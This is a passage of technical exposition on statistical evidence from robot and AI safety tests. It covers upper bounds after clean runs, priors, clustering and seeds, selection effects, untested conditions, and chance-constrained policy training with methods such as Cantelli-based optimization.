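The methods so far treat p as fixed but unknown, and their 95% describes how reliable the procedure is. A Bayesian analysis instead starts with a probability distribution for p, called the prior, which represents what the tester believed about p before the test. It then updates the prior with the test results to get the posterior distribution. Under the posterior, p has a 95% probability of being below the 95% bound, which is how many readers already interpret a confidence bound.

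A uniform prior treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely before the test. After n clean episodes, the posterior density is proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ and the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)), roughly 3/(n + 1). For the robot, this is 2.92%. In general, a uniform prior gives exactly the Clopper–Pearson bound for a test with one more clean episode, so the two methods give nearly the same bound in long tests.

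| Violations | Normal approximation | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 0% | 2.63% | 2.95% | 2.92% |
| 1 of 100 | 2.64% | 4.36% | 4.66% | 4.61% |
| 3 of 100 | 5.81% | 7.27% | 7.57% | 7.50% |
| 12 of 500 | 3.53% | 3.81% | 3.86% | 3.85% |

All figures in the table are one-sided 95% upper bounds.

The close agreement in the last two columns depends on the uniform prior. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, found that only two of the common priors meant to express ignorance lead to the 3/n rule. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, puts more weight near 0 and 1, and after the robot's clean run it gives a bound of about 1.9%, a third lower than the uniform prior gives.

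Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that no prior is neutral when the count is zero. They consider a family of symmetric priors that includes both of these priors, and show that the bound approaches zero as the prior puts more weight on values of p near 0 and 1. Symmetric priors also put half their probability on values of p above 50%, which few people would believe about a medical treatment or a robot ready for warehouse testing.

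Winkler and colleagues recommend a prior based on actual knowledge. In an example from a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, an established contrast agent for medical imaging causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new agent has caused none in 167. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the new agent's risk. Winkler and colleagues instead chose a prior with a mean of 0.15%, the old agent's risk, and a 95% chance that the new risk was below 0.75%. The posterior bound was 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the 3/n bound.

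The much lower figure is reasonable for someone who shares the prior. But the prior alone gave a bound of 0.75%, before any data from the 167 patients, so much of the reassurance came from assuming the new agent resembles the old one. A robotics company could make the same argument from an earlier version of its robot, and a regulator who doubted the resemblance would have no reason to accept the result. Data from the 167 patients can't settle that disagreement. A report that gives k and n as well as the posterior at least lets readers apply their own prior.

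Winkler and colleagues also warn against using an upper bound as an estimate. In one case they describe, a newborn tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening program that had returned about 13,000 correct negatives. Putting the 3/n bound on the false-positive rate into Bayes' rule gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. Their best estimate of the rate was lower, at 1 in 14,000, and gave a 5.3% chance. A tester who used the upper bound for the false-alarm rate of a robot's safety monitor would likewise underestimate the chance that an alarm was real.

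### What a clean run fails to exclude

A robot with a 1% chance of a violation in each episode (p = 1%) has a 37% chance of completing 100 episodes without one. A company that tested ten such robots for 100 episodes each could expect three or four to have perfect records. In a warehouse that ran each robot for 500 episodes a day, each would have about five violations a day.

A long clean run gives little assurance that an equally long future run will also be clean. After 1,000 clean episodes, the 95% upper bound on the violation probability p is 0.30%. If p were at that bound, another 1,000 episodes would, by the bound's definition, have a 5% chance of being clean and a 95% chance of including at least one violation. The data do not rule this out, but it is the worst case the bound allows and not a forecast.

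Forecasting violations requires a distribution over p. With a uniform prior, the chance that the next m episodes are all clean after n clean ones is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). For 1,000 more episodes after 1,000 clean ones, this is 1,001/2,001, so the chance of at least one violation is about 50%. The warehouse robot has only 100 clean episodes, and the same formula gives an 83% chance of at least one collision in its first day of 500 episodes. A different prior would change these figures, but a clean test would still generally give little assurance about a period of use several times as long.

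Tuyl and colleagues note that people have also wrongly extended the 3/n rule to claim that three is a reasonable upper limit for the number of events in a future experiment. If p is at its bound, three is the expected number of violations in a second run of the same length, and random variation would put the count above three about 35% of the time. Averaged over the posterior from a uniform prior, the chance of more than three violations is about 6%, so a limit of three would still fall slightly short of 95% confidence.

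### Comparing two counts

Now suppose that a second robot, trained by a different method, has three violations in 100 episodes while the first has none. Three against zero looks like a clear win. Fisher's exact test measures how easily chance could produce it. The test takes the total of three violations in 200 episodes as given and asks how they would be distributed if both robots were equally safe. The probability that all three belong to the second robot is

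(100 × 99 × 98) / (200 × 199 × 198) = 0.123.

The opposite split would be just as extreme, so the two-sided p-value (unrelated to the violation probability p) is about 0.25. Equally safe robots would differ this much in about a quarter of tests with three violations in total. The counts are therefore weak evidence of which robot is safer, but they don't show that the robots are equally safe.

If each robot runs 100 episodes and the first has no violations, the second would need six to bring the p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05, since five give 0.059. If the true violation probabilities were 0% and 3%, the second robot would reach six only 8% of the time, so a test of this size would nearly always miss an important difference. About 260 episodes per robot would detect it 80% of the time. For rates further from zero, *Physical AI* gives a similar figure of about 356 trials per policy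 to distinguish a 60% success rate from a 70% one, with the same threshold and 80% chance of detection.

Using the same 100 layouts for both robots would not make this comparison more sensitive, although it often does in other comparisons. Each of the three violations would come from a layout that the first robot handled safely. If the robots were equally safe, either one would be equally likely to be the robot that failed on each of those layouts. The chance that the same robot failed on all three is 2 × (1/2)³, which is again 0.25.

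The robot arm experiments in *SafeVLA-Bench* include both weak and strong evidence of a difference in safety. The safest tabletop policy broke a limit in 144 of 800 episodes and two others each did so in 148, a difference that chance could easily produce. In another experiment, Fan and colleagues retrained one policy to prefer safe successes over unsafe ones. It had 30 violations in 200 episodes before retraining, and the best of three retrained versions had 11. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.003, which is still convincing after correcting for the choice of the best of three.

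### Why more careful analysis cannot replace episodes

Birbil and Chi (2026), in *Local Violation Certification for Linear Predict-Then-Optimize Pipelines*, proved a limit on how much more a better statistical method could get out of a short run with no violations. They study software that feeds a prediction into an optimization program, for example to schedule power plants, but the theorem applies to any test that draws independent samples and checks each one for a violation.

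The theorem concerns the task of telling a system that never has violations from one with a violation rate of ν, where ν is at most 1/2. With β for the permitted error probability, which must be below 1/2, it says that if

n < ln(1/(2β)) / (2ν),

there are two input distributions, one with a violation rate of zero and one with a rate of ν, that no procedure can tell apart from n samples with a probability of more than 1 − β. The number of samples needed is therefore at least of the order of 1/ν.

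The proof uses the same clean-run probability as the 3/n rule. A system with no violations always produces a clean run, while a system with violation rate ν produces one with probability (1 − ν)ⁿ, which is at least e^(−2νn) when ν is at most 1/2. If n is below the stated limit, that probability is above 2β. A procedure that concludes from a clean run that there are no violations is then wrong about the second system more than 2β of the time, and one that concludes that there are violations is always wrong about the first. Choosing at random between the two conclusions cannot bring both error rates down to β either.

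For an error probability of 5%, the theorem's lower limit is about 1.15/ν episodes, or 115 for a rate of 1%. The counting rule requires 299. Most of the gap arises because an inequality in the proof is loose by a factor of almost two when ν is small. The theorem also allows a procedure to make both kinds of error, whereas the counting rule never reports violations in a system that has none. Both numbers grow in proportion to 1/ν, so a better analysis of the same samples could reduce the number of episodes by at most a constant factor. For a rate of 0.01%, the theorem still requires more than 11,500 episodes.

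Detecting that violations occur takes fewer episodes than measuring how often they occur. If the violation rate is ν, about 3/ν episodes give a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation, but a single violation gives only a rough estimate of ν. Estimating ν with a standard error of a fifth of its value requires about 25 violations, which takes around 2,500 episodes at a rate of 1% and 250,000 at 0.01%.

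The theorem leaves two ways to reduce the number of episodes needed. The tester can use importance sampling, which means drawing dangerous situations more often than they normally occur and correcting for this in the calculation. The tester can also use knowledge of the system beyond its test results. Birbil and Chi do this for pipelines in which both the prediction and the optimization are linear and the input error follows a normal distribution. They calculate the violation probability around a given input from one optimization and one value of the normal distribution, without sampling. A neural network that steers a robot among shelves and people does not have such a simple structure.

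## When the confidence calculation does not hold

The binomial bounds rest on five assumptions. The tester ran one fixed policy, the episodes were independent, they came from the distribution the claim is about, the tester chose the number of episodes in advance, and someone observed how each one ended. Published tests often break at least one of these assumptions. The bound is then usually too low, so the system looks safer than the evidence warrants.

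### Time steps are not trials

Treating time steps as independent trials can produce a bound that is far too low. The warehouse robot's 100 clean episodes contain 100,000 clean time steps. If these were independent, we could conclude with 95% confidence that the robot touches something on at most 0.003% of its steps. But the jamming robot from the first section is in contact on 2% of its steps, more than 600 times that bound, and it would still pass the same test about 13% of the time.

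Steps in one episode share a layout, and each starts where the last one ended, so most of them add little information. Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Kish's work on surveys in 1965. It is the actual variance of an estimate divided by the variance that the same number of independent observations would give. For clusters of m observations each, it is approximately

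1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between clusters. If ρ is 0, the observations are as good as independent, and if ρ is 1, each cluster is worth a single observation. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size. The confidence interval widens by the square root of the design effect.

*The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) applied the design-effect formula to a public dataset of 25,028 partial solutions to 500 questions. Some of these are stages of the same attempt, like time steps in an episode. The formula gave a design effect of 30.8 and an effective sample size of 812. Resampling whole questions gave a second estimate of the effective sample size, about 1,300.

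The remedy for correlated time steps is to count episodes instead. But episodes can also be correlated, for example if they come from one session on one robot. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, advises testers to start sessions independently where possible and otherwise to use cluster-aware calculations.

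With AI models, the clusters are often prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) discusses a published disclosure that flagged 4 of 328 test prompts, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. Users receive responses, but the rate per response cannot be calculated because the disclosure does not give the number of bad responses. For one flagged prompt, about half of the sampled responses were bad.

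### Ten seeds of 1,000 episodes

Researchers often train policies from several seeds and pool the test episodes. Suppose they test ten policies for 1,000 episodes each, and the correlation ρ between episodes from the same seed is 0.01. The design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.01 = 10.99, so the 10,000 episodes give about as much information about the training method as 910 independent ones. If no episode has a violation, the upper bound on the violation rate is 0.33%, compared with 0.03% for 10,000 independent episodes.

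A correlation of 0.01 is large for rare events. If the average violation probability is 1%, this correlation means that the violation probabilities of individual policies have a standard deviation of about one percentage point, as large as the average. Adding episodes to each seed hardly helps, because the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of seeds divided by ρ, which is 1,000 here. Spreading the same 10,000 episodes over 100 seeds would raise the effective sample size to about 5,000.

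The design effect corrects only the variance, so *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calls using the effective sample size in a binomial calculation a first-order heuristic. It recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each cluster has its own violation probability, drawn from a beta distribution. For ten clean seeds and the same ρ, this model gives a bound of about 0.13%. The bound from the effective sample size is therefore too cautious in this case, while the bound that ignores clustering is about four times too low.

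Both calculations need a value for ρ. It cannot be estimated from a clean test, because the outcomes do not vary, or estimated reliably from a few seeds. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of errors in a memory that an AI agent writes for itself, found that the variance between seeds looked close to zero with three seeds, but nine seeds gave a design effect of 3.75. Comparisons of two conditions run on the same seeds did not have this variance inflation, so a study can sometimes measure the difference between methods well even if it measures each method's own rate poorly.

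### One policy or the method that trained it

Whether training seeds matter depends on whether the claim is about one trained policy or the training method. Someone who buys one trained robot needs to know about its policy, so only that policy's episodes count. If it runs 1,000 episodes without a violation, its violation probability is at most 0.30% at 95% confidence, regardless of the results from other seeds. A researcher who recommends a training method is making a claim about policies not yet trained, so the sample size is the number of seeds.

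Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, give figures for both kinds of claim. They trained policies with their own method and seven others, using ten seeds for each method, and tested every policy for 1,000 episodes. In one task, a simulated vehicle must stay in its lane while trying to follow a winding path that leaves the lane. SAC-Lagrangian, a standard method that adjusts a penalty on violations during training, was safe in 30.0% of its 10,000 episodes. Its worst seed was safe in none, and the average over the middle seeds was 16.7%. These figures are consistent with three policies being safe in every episode and the other seven in none. If that is what happened, ρ is 1, and the 10,000 episodes are equivalent to ten observations of the method.

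Another method, model predictive shielding, switches to a recovery controller when an action looks too risky. It was safe in 97.8% of episodes overall and 96.8% for its worst seed. Chance alone would produce about that much spread among ten identical policies, so pooling the episodes does little harm.

Yun and colleagues' own method was safe in all 10,000 episodes of this task and in all 10,000 of a second task, in which a simulated drone flies a loop under a ceiling. The method uses a backup controller that steers the system toward a small region already proven safe, and a final layer that adjusts each action so that the backup stays available. A theorem guarantees safety for any policy trained this way if the equations of motion are known and the system starts in a state from which the backup works. The claim that the method is safe therefore depends more on this proof than on the results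 across seeds.

A simpler method, which only applied a heavy penalty to violations, also had 10,000 clean episodes in the lane task. No theorem covers this method, so the ten seeds are the only evidence. All ten were clean, but at 95% confidence, up to 26% of training runs could still produce a policy that would fail the same test. In the drone task, the same method had violations in about 0.1% of episodes.

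Runs with separate seeds can still share important parts of their setup. In a variant of the drone task with two added walls, all ten of Yun and colleagues' policies started from the same 1,000 initial states and used the same backup controller, the component that keeps the drone safe. The results therefore cover only one version of that controller.

The calculation also stops holding if the policy changes after the test. When Yun and colleagues switched off the final layer of one drone policy and left the trained network unchanged, the share of safe episodes fell from 100% to 0%. Yang and colleagues recommend reassessing a system as new after any safety-relevant component changes. Their example is a camera firmware update that leaves task success at 96% but makes the control loop miss its deadline.

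Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, measured how many seeds are needed to support a claim about a method. They trained eight algorithms on each of eight tasks, using 20 seeds, and computed 95% confidence intervals for the average final reward and cost. The interval was about ±90% of the average with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. With ten seeds, it ranged from about ±5% on the easiest tasks to ±30% on the hardest. On two tasks, three seeds gave a narrower interval than 20 did, because the first three runs happened to give similar results.

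These intervals are for averages, and estimating a violation probability can require even more seeds. If one training run in 20 produces a dangerous policy, ten seeds will produce no dangerous policies 60% of the time.

Older studies of average reward found similar problems. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, compared two algorithms on five seeds each and obtained a p-value of 0.031, although the algorithms performed equally well. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, ran each algorithm about 334,000 times per environment to approximate its true performance, then drew small samples from those runs. They computed confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which resamples the observed runs to estimate uncertainty. The intervals needed up to 100 seeds to be as reliable as stated, depending on how the environments were weighted.

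### Choosing after seeing the results

Training software usually saves a policy at regular intervals, and researchers choose one of these checkpoints. Suppose they test 20 checkpoints for 100 episodes each and report the best, and every checkpoint has a true violation probability of 3%. Each checkpoint has a 4.8% chance of finishing its test with no violations. If the tests are independent, there is a 62% chance that at least one checkpoint does so. The researchers would then report a 95% upper confidence bound of 2.95%, which is below the true probability. They would make this error in most such studies, although a 95% bound should be wrong in at most one out of 20.

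The simplest remedy is to test on new data. Yun and colleagues used ten episodes to choose a checkpoint for each seed, then ran 1,000 episodes for the reported result. Ten episodes are too few to choose reliably, but a bad choice only means a worse policy, which the longer test can reveal.

If fresh data are unavailable, researchers can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate β by the number of results they chose from. The chance that at least one of several statements is false is at most the sum of their separate chances of being false, so the correction works even when the results are correlated, as those of successive checkpoints are. With 20 checkpoints, β falls from 5% to 0.25%, and the bound from a clean run of 100 episodes rises from 2.95% to 5.8%. Getting back to 2.95% would take 100 more clean episodes for each checkpoint, or 2,000 in total, whereas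 retesting only the chosen checkpoint takes 100.

The same problem arises when researchers test many methods or conditions and highlight the best result. Jordan and colleagues compared eight algorithms in 14 environments and corrected for all 112 combinations. A study that applied the same correction to violation probabilities would need 768 clean episodes per combination, instead of 299, to show that each probability was at most 1%. Colas and colleagues report that some papers average only the best training runs. Readers cannot correct for that without knowing how many runs there were.

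Stopping a test when the count looks good is also a form of selection. Suppose the tester uses the four test lengths from the previous section, which run from 299 episodes with no violations allowed to 773 with up to three, and extends the test to the next length each time the robot fails to pass. A robot with a violation probability just above 1% has a 5% chance of passing at the first length and about an 11% chance of passing at one of the four, and further extensions would raise that chance.

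A tester who wants to be able to stop at any time can use a time-uniform confidence bound, which holds at all sample sizes at once with a total error rate of β. One way to construct the bound is to treat the test as a series of bets. The tester starts with a stake of 1 and bets on each episode that the violation probability p is below 1%, at odds that would be fair if p were exactly 1%. If p is 1% or more, the chance that the stake reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however long the test lasts. The tester can therefore declare with 95% confidence that p is below 1% as soon as the stake reaches 20.

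A tester who spreads the initial stake evenly over bets on every value of p from 0 to 1% reaches 20 after 449 clean episodes, or after 683 episodes with one violation. The fixed-length tests take 299 and 473, so the freedom to stop or continue requires roughly 50% more episodes.

### Interrupted episodes and empty ones

When a human operator stops a robot that seems about to hit something, nobody learns what the policy would have done. Yang and colleagues call such an episode unresolved. If n episodes include k known violations and m unresolved outcomes, the violation rate in the sample would have been between k/n and (k + m)/n without the interventions. In their example, 500 episodes have no known violations and 12 interventions, which gives a range of 0% to 2.4%. This range accounts for the unseen outcomes but not for chance variation in the sample, so it is not a confidence interval. To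 allow for both, Yang and colleagues count all 12 interventions as violations, which gives an upper confidence bound of 3.86%.

Leaving out the 12 episodes would give a bound of 0.61%, and counting them as safe would give 0.60%. Both are about six times lower than the 3.86% bound, but they are biased toward making the robot look safe, because operators tend to step in when a violation looks likely. The 3.86% bound may be far too high if the operators were cautious. A reviewer could try to reclassify some episodes, but Yang and colleagues warn that calling an intervention precautionary does not show that the robot would have been safe without it.

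If all 12 interventions prevented a violation, the 0.60% figure is a valid bound on the violation probability of the robot and its operator together, but not of the robot alone once the company removes the operator.

Some episodes end before any danger can arise. In a simulated test of robot arms, *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026) found that five of 200 scenarios counted as successes after about 0.3 seconds, before the policy had meaningfully acted. A policy that did nothing would have had a success rate of 2.5%. The study removed these scenarios and reported results for the remaining 195.

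Episodes that end early like this always count as clean in a safety count. Five in 200 barely change the upper bound after a clean test, which is 1.49% with them and 1.52% without. But if half of the warehouse robot's 100 episodes ended before it came near a person, the upper bound for the other half would be 5.8% instead of 2.95%. The exclusion in the robot arm study was legitimate because the same five scenarios ended early in every evaluation, whichever policy was running. Removing episodes because of what a particular policy did in them would be another form of selection.

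A failure can also end an episode early. In Tomilin and colleagues' benchmark, a fall ends the episode for five of the eight types of robot, so a robot that falls immediately has little time to accumulate cost. One task, in which a walking robot has to avoid hazards on a path, corrects for this by adding a cost for the fall itself.

### Conditions the test never sampled

A bound on p applies only to the distribution that generated the test episodes. Yang and colleagues give the example of a hospital robot that has to work at night, on a wet floor, in a crowded corridor with a wheelchair user. They point out that 100,000 daytime runs in an empty corridor do not cover this case. A robot that always fails in these conditions and one that never does could produce the same daytime results, so no number of daytime runs can distinguish them.

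If a share w of real episodes takes place in conditions that the test left out, and the bound for the tested conditions is u, the overall violation probability could be as high as

(1 − w)u + w.

After 100,000 daytime episodes without a violation, u is 0.003%. If w is 1%, the overall probability could still be slightly over 1%. More daytime episodes would reduce only u.

Violations can also become more common when the test covered every condition but the mix changes. In another of Yang and colleagues' examples, a robot succeeds in 98%, 95%, 86% and 94% of episodes in four kinds of situation. The third kind grows from 5% to 20% of the work and the first shrinks from 60% to 40%, with a small increase in the second. The overall failure rate rises from 3.8% to 5.75%, although the robot's success rate in each kind of situation stays the same. To recalculate the overall rate for a new mix, a reader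 needs separate counts for each kind of situation.

Yang and colleagues also propose a release rule that does not depend on the mix of conditions. It requires the upper bound on unsafe behavior to be below the limit in each safety-critical condition. This needs no Bonferroni correction, because a robot that is unsafe in one condition can pass only if the test for that condition wrongly passes it, which has a probability of at most β. But the rule takes many episodes. Four features of the surroundings with three settings each make 81 combinations, and showing a violation probability of at most 1% in each combination takes at least 24,219 episodes. The rule also does not cover unlisted conditions.

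Formal certificates computed from samples have the same limit, because they bound a probability under the sampled distribution. Conformal prediction, for example, uses past scores to set a threshold that the next score will exceed only with a chosen probability. Yang and colleagues note that this guarantee can weaken when conditions change or when successive scores depend on each other.

Yun and colleagues' theorem covers every starting state from which the backup controller works, so it does not depend on which of those states are sampled or how often. It does depend on the equations of motion. If a real drone carried a load that the equations left out, the theorem would no longer apply to it. The 10,000 clean simulated episodes could not have revealed the problem, because the simulator used the same equations.

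## What a chance constraint requires and how policies are trained to meet it

Chance constraints come from stochastic programming, the study of optimization problems that contain random quantities. Geng and Xie (2019), in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*, trace the first one to work that Charnes and colleagues published in 1958. Charnes and Cooper developed the idea further in 1959. In these problems a planner has to choose x, such as the output of a power plant, before learning the value of ξ, such as tomorrow's demand. The planner looks for the cheapest x that satisfies

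P( f(x, ξ) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where f is positive whenever something goes wrong. In reinforcement learning, x is the whole policy and ξ is everything random in an episode, so the condition becomes p ≤ δ. It amounts to a limit on a quantile. With a budget of 25 and a tolerance of 2%, at least 98% of episodes must cost 25 or less. Financial analysts call this quantile the value at risk.

### Limits on a step, an episode and a total cost

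Three different requirements go by the name of chance constraint:

- A per-step limit requires the probability of being in an unsafe state to be at most δ at each time step.
- A joint limit requires the probability of entering an unsafe state at any point in the episode to be at most δ. Geng and Xie credit this form to Miller and Wagner (1965).
- A limit on total cost requires P(C > d) ≤ δ. If the cost counts unsafe steps and the budget is zero, this is the same as the joint limit.

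A per-step limit is much weaker than a joint limit with the same δ. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. If the warehouse robot has at most a 0.1% chance of contact at each of 100 steps, its chance of any contact in the episode is at most 100 × 0.1% = 10%. The actual chance depends on how the contacts cluster. With exactly a 0.1% chance at each step, it would be 9.5% if steps were independent and 0.1% if every contact lasted the whole episode. The per-step limit alone guarantees only the 10% bound, and for an episode of 1,000 steps it guarantees nothing about the chance of any contact, because the sum reaches 100%.

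A designer can also use the union bound to derive a per-step limit from a per-episode one. To keep the chance of a contact to at most 1% over a 100-step episode, it is enough to require at most 0.01% per step. This limit is often stricter than necessary because the bound allows for the worst case, in which no two contacts fall in the same episode.

Pfrommer, Gautam and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Chance-constrained Model Predictive Control*, used a per-step limit. Their controller plans several steps ahead with a known linear model of the system and corrects any action that would make an unsafe state too likely. The safe region has several straight boundaries, so they used the union bound again and divided the tolerance equally among the boundaries. If the noise is normally distributed, the limit for each boundary is met exactly when the predicted position is at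 least a certain number of standard deviations away from it. For a tolerance of 1%, that number is 2.33 with one boundary and 2.81 with four.

Pfrommer and colleagues guarantee that, during training, the expected number of unsafe states in T steps is at most δT, where δ is the tolerance. A tolerance of 0.1% would allow 1,000 unsafe states on average in a million steps. In a simulated quadrotor experiment, they had none in a million steps because they shrank the safe region to leave a margin, which the tolerance does not require.

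### Why the constraint is hard to optimize

Optimization is easiest when the set of acceptable choices is convex, meaning that any mixture of two acceptable choices is also acceptable. Under a chance constraint, this set is often not convex. Suppose a person steps into aisle A in 1% of episodes and into aisle B in another 1%, and the robot can stop in time only if it is driving at 1 meter per second or less. With a tolerance of 1%, the robot may drive at 2 meters per second in either aisle if it stays at 1 in the other. Driving at 1.5 in both aisles is halfway between these two choices, but it gives a violation probability of 2%, which exceeds the tolerance.

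A training method that improves the policy by small changes can get stuck in such a set. If speed earns more reward in aisle B, a robot that is fast in aisle A would have to slow down in A, and lose reward, before it could speed up in B. Geng and Xie report that chance-constrained optimization is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every large instance in reasonable time. Even checking whether one candidate meets the constraint can be hard, because it requires computing a probability over many random quantities at once. They describe a single constraint that is linear in normally distributed noise as perhaps the only case that is easy both to solve and to check.

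Sequential decisions add another difficulty. The mean total cost is the sum of the steps' mean costs, but the violation probability depends on how the costs combine within an episode. Suppose each of two steps has a 50% chance of costing 10 and costs 0 otherwise, and the budget is 15. The mean total is 10 regardless of how the two costs are related. The violation probability is 25% if the costs are independent, 50% if they always occur together, and zero if they never do.

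The best action also depends on what has already happened. A robot that has used 24 of its 25 units should avoid a narrow gap that it could reasonably try with its full budget. A policy that receives only the current positions of the robot and the shelves cannot tell these two situations apart.

The usual repair is to add the remaining budget to the state. It starts at d and falls by the cost of each step:

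b₀ = d, bₜ₊₁ = bₜ − cₜ.

Because costs are never negative, an episode stays within budget exactly when no step costs more than the remaining budget, as Wachi and colleagues prove in their survey. A policy that sees the remaining budget can become more careful as it runs out. The violation probability p can also be written as an ordinary expected cost. If a separate cost is 1 at the step where the remaining budget first drops below zero and 0 at every other step, its mean total per episode is p. Any method for expected-cost constraints can then use δ as the limit on this cost.

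The drawbacks are a larger state and a sparse training signal. A policy with a violation probability of 0.5% is penalized in about five of every 1,000 episodes, and the other 995 provide no information about which actions bring it closer to a violation. An estimate of p from those 1,000 episodes has a standard error of about 45% of p. As the policy becomes safer, it has fewer violations to learn from, and this scarcity also makes small violation rates hard to measure in a test.

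### Replacing the probability with something easier

Many methods therefore train policies to meet a stricter condition that implies the chance constraint. Each such condition excludes some policies that meet the chance constraint itself.

The simplest substitute is the strict limit on average cost from the first section, which rests on Markov's inequality, p ≤ E[C]/d. The mean cost can be at most δd, which is 0.5 for a budget d of 25 and a tolerance δ of 2%. The inequality doesn't account for how much costs vary, so the limit has to be low enough for the worst case. A robot with a cost of exactly 20 in every episode never exceeds the budget, but its mean cost is 40 times the limit.

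Cantelli's inequality, also known as the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, uses the standard deviation σ as well as the mean μ. It follows from applying Markov's inequality to a square. For any λ > 0 and u ≥ 0, a cost at least λ above its mean makes (C − μ + u)² at least (λ + u)², so

P(C − μ ≥ λ) ≤ E[(C − μ + u)²] / (λ + u)² = (σ² + u²) / (λ + u)².

The right side is smallest at u = σ²/λ, where it equals σ²/(σ² + λ²). Setting λ to d − μ and requiring the result to be at most δ gives

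μ + σ √((1 − δ)/δ) ≤ d.

At a tolerance of 2%, the square root is √49, so the mean must be at least seven standard deviations below the budget. The required margin is 4.4 standard deviations at 5% and 31.6 at 0.1%. If costs were known to be normally distributed, 2.05 standard deviations would be enough for 2%. For a robot with a budget of 25, a standard deviation of 3 and a 2% tolerance, Cantelli's inequality limits the mean to 4, while a normal distribution would allow a mean of 18.8. The larger margin makes the condition valid for every distribution with that mean and standard deviation.

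Conditional value at risk at level δ is the average cost of the worst fraction δ of episodes. If it is at most d, then p is at most δ. If p were greater than δ, more than a fraction δ of episodes would cost more than d, so the worst fraction δ would consist entirely of such episodes and its average would also exceed d.

All four policies in this table satisfy a chance constraint with a budget of 25 and a tolerance of 2%:

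| Episode costs | Violation probability | Mean (limit 0.5) | Mean plus 7 standard deviations (limit 25) | Average of worst 2% (limit 25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cost 20 | 0 | 20, fails | 20, holds | 20, holds |
| 1% cost 30, the rest 15 | 1% | 15.2, fails | 25.6, fails | 22.5, holds |
| 0.04% cost 1,000, the rest 0 | 0.04% | 0.4, holds | 140, fails | 20, holds |
| 1% cost 1,000, the rest 0 | 1% | 10, fails | 706, fails | 500, fails |

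Of the three substitutes, conditional value at risk rejects the fewest policies, because any policy that passes the Markov or the Cantelli condition also passes this one. In the last row, all three substitutes reject a policy that the chance constraint accepts, because they depend on the size of a violation and the chance constraint does not. This rejection may be desirable to a designer who worries about severe violations.

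### Cantelli constrained policy optimization

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Value-at-Risk Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained policies with the Cantelli condition. In a September 2026 revision, they call the method Canary, for Cantelli constrained policy optimization. They argue for it by comparing how many episodes in a training batch inform each method's estimate. In a batch of N episodes with violation probability p and tolerance δ, the direct method relies on the roughly pN violations, and conditional value at risk depends on the worst δN or so episodes. Cantelli uses the mean and standard deviation, to which every episode with any cost contributes. If N is 1,000, p is 0.5% and δ is 2%, the direct method has five informative episodes, conditional value at risk has 20, and Cantelli has up to 1,000. They prove that, under certain conditions on the cost distribution, the relative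 variance of each estimate is inversely proportional to these numbers.

The advantage depends on costs that build up gradually, like energy use. If nearly all episodes have zero cost and the rest are violations, the Cantelli estimate is based on no more data than a violation count.

To train for the condition, the algorithm needs the variance of the total cost, which is not a sum of separate step costs. Here the enlarged state helps again. If yₜ is the cost accumulated before step t, then

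C² = Σ (cₜ² + 2yₜcₜ).

For example, an episode with costs of 3 and then 4 gives 9 + (16 + 2 × 3 × 4) = 49, the square of 7. Once the state includes the accumulated cost, the mean of C² is an ordinary expected sum, so standard methods can estimate how an action affects it.

The algorithm then changes the policy in small steps, as constrained policy optimization does, and predicts the effect of each step from episodes of the current policy. If any small step is predicted to satisfy the Cantelli condition and keep the mean within budget, the algorithm chooses the one with the highest predicted reward. If it can only keep the mean within budget, it gets as close to the Cantelli condition as possible. If it can do neither, it lowers the mean. Because the predictions are approximate, none of these updates is guaranteed to satisfy the chance constraint. Tangri and Calliess prove an upper bound on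 how much the policy can violate the Cantelli condition after an update, but that bound is above zero.

One of the paper's test environments, IcyLake, is a small grid that a simulated agent has to cross. In the paper's first version, each tile of deep snow cost 2. Each ice tile cost 0.5, plus another 10 if the agent slipped, which happened 10% of the time, so ice had a lower average cost of 1.5. The agent was allowed at most a 5% chance of exceeding a total budget of 15. On a path of six ice tiles, two slips would exceed the budget, and the chance of at least two was 11%. Six tiles of snow always cost 12. Methods that limited or ignored the average cost chose ice, and the Cantelli method chose snow.

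The September revision has a stricter main experiment, with a tolerance of 2% and 30 seeds in each of three environments: IcyLake, PointGoal (a navigation task), and EcoAnt (in which a simulated four-legged robot runs forward while limiting its energy use). The observed violation rate was below 2% for 82 of the 90 seeds. That is a good result for a method that received no tuning, but about one training run in 11 missed the target.

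The researchers also varied the tolerance on IcyLake, with a budget of 15 and 500 seeds. The observed violation rates were between a quarter and half of the tolerance. Some gap is expected because Cantelli's inequality has to hold for every distribution. The gap could have been far larger. A normally distributed cost with a mean seven standard deviations below the budget would exceed the budget about once in a trillion episodes. IcyLake's costs are probably closer to the inequality's worst case because a slip adds a large cost all at once.

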